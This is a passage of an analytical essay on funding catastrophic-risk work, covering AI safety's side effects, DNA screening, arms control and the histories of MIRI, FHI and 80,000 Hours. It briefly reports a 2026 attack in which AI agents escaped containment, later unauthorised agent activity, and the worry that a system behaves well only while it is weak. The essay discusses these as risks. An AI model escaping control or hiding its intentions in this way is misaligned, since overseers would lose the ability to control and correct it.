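Some work on safety also makes AI more useful, which attracts investment and brings AGI nearer. The best-known example is a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it to teach machines what people want, and it later helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

Donors have run into the same problem. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million through their foundation in 2017. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Forbes India describes both firms as partly founded on effective altruist principles. The two firms now lead the AI race that worries many effective altruists. The firms' supporters can answer that someone else would have built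 such systems anyway, perhaps with less care, but nobody can test that claim.

Nick Bostrom defended AI safety work in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015). He thought that if 100 talented people joined AI safety and another 100 joined AI development, the overall effect would be clearly good, even if faster development was harmful. This was because the safety field was so small that 100 people would transform it, while another 100 would have little effect on the much larger development field.

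That argument has weakened as the safety field has grown. Adding 100 people to a field of 50 would be about 1.6 doublings, but adding them to a field of 1,100 is about an eighth of a doubling. AI development has also grown enormously, so another 100 people would speed it up less than they would have in 2015.

McAleese's guess gives a rough test for a single project. If a project removes 0.1 percentage points of risk but brings AGI forward by more than about five weeks, the lost preparation time adds more risk than the project removes. Few projects could plausibly speed up a whole industry by that much. A widely copied training method might, but an inspection of one company's monitoring almost certainly would not.

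Bostrom pointed to a related problem in biology. A donor who pays for a safe branch of a subject may free other donors to fund a riskier neighbouring branch.

### Screening, detection and mirror life

Biosecurity has more testable measures, though not all the tests have gone well. Many DNA suppliers already screen customers' orders voluntarily, probably at their own expense. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* puts outside donations for such work at between $1 million and $10 million a year. At that price, even a small reduction in risk would be good value.

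In a supervised exercise in 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed orders that careful screening should have stopped, and 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled them. Two years later, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often missed them. The team worked with the software's makers on an update, which caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The update shows that people can improve this defence fairly quickly once they know where it fails. But it does not help with suppliers that do not screen, and the tests covered only the software, not attempts by real attackers.

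Early detection of a new pathogen would give governments more time to respond. How well detection works depends on the place and the disease. Testing sewage, for example, is much easier where most of it goes through treatment plants, and most useful against an infection that spreads before people know they are ill. Effort in this area has recently fallen. Think Global Health reports that a $2.5 billion shortfall at the World Health Organization has delayed disease surveillance and led to staff cuts, after the United States withdrew about a fifth of the organisation's funding.

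The response to mirror life is the clearest sign that a small amount of work can change what people do. Warnings about the risk turned some researchers who had hoped to make mirror bacteria against the idea, and US government funding ended within two years. Nobody knows how much risk this removed. But the warnings came before any company or army depended on the technology, and researchers had to give up very little to follow them.

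AI safety advocates cannot easily copy this. Their equivalent would have been to persuade the few people who wanted to build AGI to stop before it became profitable.

### Arms control and its missing donors

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now. Treaties helped bring the number down and let each side inspect the other's arsenal, but the end of the Cold War also removed much of the reason for keeping so many. It is therefore hard to say how much of the fall was due to arms control.

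One episode is stronger evidence for the value of donations. As the Soviet Union collapsed, the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, was funding research at Harvard on what would happen to Soviet weapons. That work helped Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar design a programme, passed in 1991, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle thousands of warheads. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the warheads on their territory. A modest grant had influenced a large government budget when politicians needed a plan.

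Fewer warheads do not necessarily make a war less likely, and those that remain are enough for the worst war modelled in the famine study by Lili Xia and colleagues. Arms control has also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

Private funding has shrunk as well. The MacArthur Foundation, long the largest private donor in the field, announced in 2021 that it would leave. Some donors remain, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, still runs a fund for nuclear weapons policy. On the logarithmic model, halving a field's money doubles the value of the next dollar. But if specialists retire or change careers for lack of funding, fewer people are left for the next dollar to support, and *k* may fall along with *R*.

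Whether AI work or nuclear work is the better use of an extra dollar depends heavily on whose risk estimates one uses. Suppose private donors spend a tenth as much on nuclear work as on AI. Ord's figures make AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, so an extra dollar would still reduce risk ten times as much if spent on AI. The tournament specialists' median estimates of extinction risk are 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear war, so the dollar would reduce risk nearly twice as much if spent on nuclear work. Governments spend far more than donors on nuclear security, so including their money would move the comparison back towards AI.

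### Whether the incidents of 2026 count as warnings

A danger is easier to reduce if it causes small disasters before large ones. Engineers made flying safer by investigating crashes, and a minor outbreak can reveal a hospital's weaknesses before a major one. A step risk such as the first superintelligence might give people no such chance to learn. If smaller AI accidents do happen first, work on AI risk is more tractable than Yudkowsky feared in 2008.

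Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, thinks it was such an accident. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* also treats the year's incidents as warning shots.

The attack has several features of a useful warning. The damage was limited, the agents left records, and within weeks three outside researchers had produced a 91-page report on the agents' actions. However, the newsletter Platformer points out that no American law required OpenAI to reveal so much. If AI companies can choose whether investigators examine such incidents, as airlines cannot after a crash, the next warning may never become public.

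The lesson may also be too narrow. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Closing the holes these agents used is a good test of whether people can contain agents of similar ability. But Yudkowsky fears a system that behaves well only while it is weak. Such a system would give no warning of this sort, and a run of successful repairs could make people too confident about it.

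A warning also has to reach people with the power to act. When Altman met members of Congress after the attack, reporters asked whether it had come up, and he said "not really". The essay *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* says that society is still mostly not waking up to AI risk, but expresses hope that the attack might yet push politicians to act. OpenAI did react, as the pauses show, and it has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

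Politicians might also mistake the attack for a computer security problem and pass rules on hacking that do nothing about agents escaping human control. Or they might regulate too heavily. Tuna argues that early accidents at nuclear power stations led the United States to regulate the industry almost out of existence, which held back a source of clean energy for decades. She thinks more thoughtful rules beforehand could have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation.

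## When a risk merits its own organisation

A funder who decides that a risk deserves more effort must also choose who should do the work. They could pay for a dedicated organisation, add a team to a body that covers many risks, or encourage an existing general body to narrow its focus. They may believe the risk is enormous and still think a particular organisation is a poor way to reduce it.

In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Holden Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and deserved serious discussion, but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. It bothered him that the usual arguments for existential-risk charities would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the plan or the people. He also thought that projects with visible results in the short or medium term were more accountable and more likely to succeed.

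In the comments, Nick Beckstead compared a donation to a vote. In some American swing states, a voter has perhaps a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and voting can still be worth the trouble. Karnofsky replied that he objected because he could not set even a very low minimum for the institute's chance of success, not because the chance was small. Another reader asked what would happen if a charity trying to reduce an existential risk caused the catastrophe instead.

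### What a dedicated body gains and loses

Specialising makes most sense where expertise takes years to build. Few people understand both virology and the way governments write safety rules, and those who do are more likely to stay in the field if they have a stable job in it. A dedicated body can also take on work that nobody else considers their responsibility. Health ministries already prepare for influenza, but in 2000 no ministry had the job of making superhuman AI safe. A clear task helps, because staff and donors can then tell whether the organisation is making progress.

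The organisation also has to be big enough to function. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) counts 50 main staff, with 15 in operations and three in the chief executive's office, so more than a third of the staff handle work such as hiring, finance and planning. A team of five would struggle to do all this itself, so it may do better inside a university or a larger charity.

Specialising has drawbacks too. An organisation devoted to one risk would have to dismiss its staff if it concluded that the risk was tiny, which gives the staff a reason to avoid that conclusion. An organisation that covers only AI may also miss people who would have come for advice about pandemics and then learned about AI. And if a specialised organisation has chosen the wrong risk, it may be unable to switch.

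A simple model shows how confident a funder should be before accepting this last cost. Suppose two organisations each have money for ten years. One works only on AI. The other works on AI for five years, by which time it has learned whether AI or pandemics matter more, and then works on whichever does. A year's work on the right risk is worth 1 if the generalist does it and *m* if the specialist does, while work on the wrong risk is worth nothing. If *p* is the chance that AI is the right risk, the specialist can expect to achieve 10*mp* and the generalist 5*p* + 5. The specialist does better if

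*p* > 1/(2*m* − 1)

A specialist who is 30% more productive is the better choice if the funder is at least 63% sure about AI. If the specialist is only 10% more productive, the funder has to be 83% sure. The model slightly undervalues specialists, because in practice they can change direction and generalists lose time when they switch.

### How earlier organisations fared

The table compares six bodies, most of which have now existed for long enough to judge.

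| Body and founding year | Why people founded it | When they expected the danger | Main work | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute, 1986 | To prepare society for nanotechnology | Within decades | Conferences, prizes, safety guidelines | Active, but now covers several technologies |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 1998 | To prepare the United States for biological attack | At any time | Research, exercises, advice to governments | Active, and also covers natural epidemics |
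| Singularity Institute, now MIRI, 2000 | To build superhuman AI | Saw no danger at first | Alignment research, then public warnings | Active, and wants AI development to stop |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2002 | To prepare for molecular manufacturing | By about 2025 | Papers and policy proposals | Largely inactive since the early 2010s |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 | To study humanity's long-term prospects | No single date | Research on many risks | Closed in 2024 |
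| GovAI, 2016 | To study how to govern AI | In the coming decades | Policy research and training | Active and growing |

The Singularity Institute, now MIRI, changed its purpose the most. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the donors Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. According to MIRI, they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon gave up this assumption but still planned to build the AI. On its tax returns from 2000 to 2006, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute later concentrated on the theory of how to align such a system.

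MIRI (2024) announced another change of course, from technical research to public communication and policy, with enough money in reserve for about two years. It now says on its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". It considers human extinction the default outcome and wants all AI development to stop until somebody has solved alignment.

The institute therefore failed by its own standard. It did keep working on the problem for more than a decade when hardly anyone else would, and many of today's alignment researchers first learned about the subject from its writing. But it also helped the people it now wants to stop. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors, through the institute's Singularity Summit in 2010.

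This history weakens the usual worry about lock-in, since the institute went from trying to build superhuman AI to trying to prevent it. But it always worked on AI, and an organisation can be quite flexible about methods and still be unlikely to switch to a different risk, such as pandemics.

The two nanotechnology organisations were preparing for a technology that did not arrive. K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson helped found the Foresight Institute in the year Drexler published *Engines of Creation*. It survived by broadening its work to include AI, neurotechnology, longevity and space. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology was tied much more closely to one forecast. Its founders, Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, thought molecular manufacturing would almost certainly exist by about 2025, and they wanted governments to be ready for it. The centre faded long before that date.

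Founding the centre was not necessarily a mistake. It cost little, and if its forecast had been right, its work might have mattered a lot. Closing a small organisation that is no longer needed is also a reasonable outcome. The Foresight Institute kept its staff and supporters together, but it had to become a different kind of organisation to do so.

Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute never had to commit to one technology. Its researchers wrote about AI, engineered pathogens, nanotechnology and the ethics of the far future, and moved between these subjects as their views changed. It closed because of a quarrel with its host, Oxford's philosophy faculty, not for lack of purpose. It had attracted large grants, including about £13 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018, but in 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money, and late in 2023 decided not to renew the remaining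 staff's contracts.

Some of its work survived in specialised organisations. GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI, grew out of a research group there and left Oxford in 2021. It began on the premise that AI was likely to transform the world in the coming decades, which GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes as speculative at the time. A general institute had given a few people time to work on this idea, and they set up their own organisation once the work needed a larger staff.

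The biosecurity centre at Johns Hopkins University had more experience and evidence to draw on when it started. Its founder, D. A. Henderson, had led the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and biological weapons already existed. In June 2001 the centre helped run an exercise called Dark Winter, in which former senior officials had to respond to a simulated smallpox attack. A few months later, someone posted anthrax to American journalists and senators. In October 2019 the centre helped run another exercise, about a new coronavirus.

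Such a centre is useful for ordinary outbreaks even if nobody ever releases a pathogen that could end civilisation. These outbreaks also give its staff frequent chances to learn what works. But good exercises do not make governments act, as the response to COVID-19 a few months later showed.

### Why 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus

Unlike these cases, 80,000 Hours was a successful general organisation that chose to specialise. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but still advised on a wide range of causes, including global health, factory farming and nuclear weapons. In early 2025, it announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI.

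80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three reasons for the decision. AGI might arrive much sooner than most of the organisation's staff had expected five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled on laws for AI, so people could still influence them. And 80,000 Hours had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well while also producing new material on everything else.

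The organisation kept its old articles and interviews online, although it might promote them less. It went ahead with a new edition of its general career guide and continued to list jobs unrelated to AI on its job board, but with a higher bar for including them. Biosecurity and nuclear security stayed within its remit where they overlapped with AI. Staff were to choose projects by how much they would help AI go well, rather than how closely they related to AI.

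The podcast changed more. Only about 12 of its 38 main episodes in 2024 focused on AI, and the team expected to raise that share to roughly 80% over the next two years. Luisa Rodriguez, one of the hosts, said she was very sad to be doing less on subjects such as global health and the welfare of invertebrates, but she supported the change.

### What readers objected to

Many people in effective altruism had first heard of it through 80,000 Hours. In a 2024 survey of the community, 59% of respondents said the organisation was important in getting them involved, more than named any other factor (80,000 Hours, 2025). Readers who replied to the announcement feared that a narrower organisation would bring in fewer people. One of them had found the movement while looking for general career advice and was fairly sure he would have skipped a website about AI careers. He had since managed the French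 translation of the career guide, and had given the largest part of his donations to AI the year before.

The student group at the University of Chicago asked everyone who finished its introductory course to apply for a session with 80,000 Hours' advisers. One of the group's organisers said it would probably now have to send these students elsewhere. Somebody replied that if 80,000 Hours had strong views about where its advice led, it was better for students to know.

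Others worried about causes other than AI. One reader, Rocky, pointed out that if AGI was five years away, specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics needed to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast. Rocky would have preferred to keep the general organisation and create a separate one for AI. The essay *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* criticised the organisation for apparently not consulting or warning anyone in public beforehand, without judging the decision itself.

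The announcement cited a Metaculus forecast as evidence, but a reader pointed out that an AI could satisfy the forecast question by passing a few tests and assembling a complicated model car. Doing so would not show that it could replace people at most jobs. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, agreed that the question was a mediocre measure of AGI and said he had included the forecast mainly to show how far expectations had moved.

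Another reader suggested that 80,000 Hours promise to return to a broader focus if, for example, investment in AI fell below a stated sum or models had not passed a stated test by 2030. People who cared about other causes would then know that the change was reversible.

In the most useful exchange, a critic argued that 80,000 Hours should stay general because at least one organisation should give career advice across many causes, and it had the reputation and experience to do so. Somebody replied that there should also be at least one strong organisation for careers in AI safety, and that 80,000 Hours could become that organisation faster than anyone else. If both are right, the choice depends on which gap would do more harm while it lasted and which one others could fill more quickly.

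### How the organisation replied

80,000 Hours told its critics that it wanted to help solve the world's most pressing problems, and that getting people into effective altruism had never been its purpose. It thought that working on AI was now its best way to help. Arden Koehler, who runs the website, accepted that the change might shrink the audience, but hoped the urgency of AI would attract older people whom the earlier message had not reached. She said that if AI progressed slowly, the organisation's reputation might suffer, but the world would probably be better off.

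The staff said that a separate organisation would take a lot of time and work, and that a new website would have to build an audience from nothing. They also thought it would be misleading to keep a general website that did not convey how urgent they considered AI. They directed people with other interests to Probably Good, which gives broader career advice, and Animal Advocacy Careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the wider movement, said it would keep promoting the movement's principles instead of a single cause and might fill some of the gaps.

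The suggestion that somebody else could fill the gap is more convincing for animal welfare, which already had its own career adviser, than for nuclear weapons, which had none. 80,000 Hours acknowledged this when it said there was room for a new organisation to advise on careers in biosecurity or nuclear security.

### What has happened since

The organisation had the equivalent of about 37 full-time staff and contractors in 2024 and 50 main staff by February 2026. Its most visible success is a 34-minute video about the scenario *AI 2027*, which had more than five million views by September 2025. Mostly because of the organisation's videos, people spent more than twice as much time with its material in the first part of 2025 as in all of 2024.

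The other results are mixed. 80,000 Hours missed its job board targets in late 2025 because staff were busy with another project, and employers received more weak candidates through the board than in 2024. Website visits fell, which the organisation attributes mainly to spending less on marketing. Advisers raised their bar for applicants, which reduced calls by about a fifth.

These figures cannot show whether the decision was right. Watching a video is very different from changing career, and nobody knows how many people would have gone into biosecurity or nuclear policy if the organisation had stayed general. The community survey that ranked it first predates the change, so a later one might show whether fewer people now arrive that way. 80,000 Hours (2026) reported in an August job advertisement that roughly half the people eventually hired for posts its recruiters had tried to fill had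 never been in its database. This gives some support to readers' worry about lost audiences, because an organisation that needs to find people it doesn't already know has a reason to keep a wide audience.

Its forecasts have also changed. The announcement originally said that AGI was plausible by 2030. Some time after January 2026 the organisation revised this to "within the next decade", because it now considered arrival between 2030 and 2035 more likely than arrival by 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance. Expectations then shifted back. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls recording a video about why experts had come to expect AGI later, but evidence of faster progress accumulated before he could publish it. An organisation that changed its strategy with every such shift would struggle to finish its projects.

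That is a good reason to set a high threshold for reversing course, but the threshold is still vague. In the strategy it published in May, 80,000 Hours (2026) said it would change its work if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem. This leaves the decision with its own staff, whom it has increasingly hired to work on AI. The reader who asked for stated conditions wanted a test that outsiders could apply too.

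### How donors decide which bodies exist

Coefficient Giving has more influence over whether a risk gets its own organisation than any argument about organisational design. Its $160 million for Resolution lets a new alignment group start with far more money than the Singularity Institute had in its first decade. When one donor provides so much of a field's funding, a group that the donor turns down may never open, however good its case.

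A large donor can also make specialising safer. If the funder spreads its money across many causes, each organisation it supports can concentrate on one. Coefficient Giving, for example, recently raised its near-term commitment to GiveWell's grants to $1 billion, and most of those grants go to global health (*EA Organisation Updates thread*, 2026). This works only if the funder also pays for the general work that specialising organisations give up. When 80,000 Hours stopped researching careers outside AI, part of its critics' concern was who would pay for a replacement.

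New wealth from AI companies could give a new organisation more potential donors, which would make it easier to survive one rejection. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many of the firm's employees have promised shares as well. But if most of these donors made their money at the same few companies and know one another, their judgements may be less independent than one would expect from so many people.

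These donors' shares would probably lose value if a government stopped AI development, as MIRI wants. Some of them may support such a campaign anyway, but a group that depends on their money might hesitate to start one. For biosecurity, the problem is that donors would have less to give if investors lost faith in AI, even though pathogens would be as dangerous as before. A biosecurity centre that relies on AI fortunes should therefore keep larger reserves than one with a government contract.

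The movement had one such shock in November 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ended a large source of grants. 80,000 Hours then lent its chief executive to its parent charity, which needed help with the aftermath, and he did not return. Until January 2024, 80,000 Hours had no permanent replacement and found it hard to make long-term plans. It became independent of the parent charity in April 2025.

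Donors may also put too much into fields that already have many applicants. The essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* argues that the movement would do more good if it spread people and money more widely. AI safety has several training programmes, while subjects such as space governance have almost none, so a funder that waits for good applications will keep finding them in AI. To get them in another field, it may first have to pay a few people to build that field, as Oxford's institute did for AI governance.

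### Tests for a dedicated body

These histories suggest five questions for anyone thinking of founding or funding one:

- Does anyone else already have the job, and are they doing it?
- Does the work need a lasting group of specialists, or could two or three people do it inside a broader institution?
- Could an outsider tell within a few years whether the work was succeeding?
- Can the body pay its staff for several years if one donor leaves or the technology is late?
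- What would lead it to close or change its purpose, and who would decide?

AGI justifies dedicated bodies because the work needs people who understand the systems in detail, and ordinary regulators have few of them. But dozens of such bodies now exist, so the founders of a new one should be able to name work that the others aren't doing. Independent inspection of AI companies is a good candidate because outsiders can check whether an inspector found a way round a company's monitoring. Research on aligning a superintelligence is harder to judge, so its funders should agree in advance what would count as a lack of progress.

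80,000 Hours added a lot by specialising in AI when the field had little career support. A second general organisation that did the same would add less to AI, and would leave even fewer places to get advice for somebody who wants to prevent a nuclear war. For an organisation with a broad audience, a strong AI team may now be more valuable than a complete change of focus.

Narrow biological AI fits better inside biosecurity organisations. The people who test a protein-design model need to know which proteins are dangerous, and the most practical safeguard, DNA screening, also catches threats that involve no AI. An institute that dealt only with the models might miss much of the problem. Screening is specific enough to merit its own organisation, and one already exists. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science opened in Geneva in 2024 to develop shared standards and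 tools for companies that make DNA. Biosecurity groups will still need some machine-learning specialists of their own, because general-purpose models are improving quickly at biology.

Mirror life suits a small organisation with a limited task. Until recently no institution had the job of preventing it, and few people understand the science. The aim is also clear enough to check, since it consists of an international rule against making mirror cells and a way to detect violations. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a small charity, already brings scientists and officials together to discuss where research should stop. An organisation of this kind could hand its work to existing regulators once the rules were in place, but it should not close as soon as a treaty is signed, because somebody would have to watch for new techniques that make mirror bacteria easier to create.

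Nanotechnology does not currently need a new organisation. There is no working assembler to study, and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology has shown how hard it is to sustain a group on a forecast alone. One or two researchers at a broader institute could follow the subject and say in advance what would change their minds, such as a machine that can build useful products from individual molecules and make its own parts. If AI systems began to solve the chemical problems that have held back Drexler's idea, those researchers could recruit a larger team.
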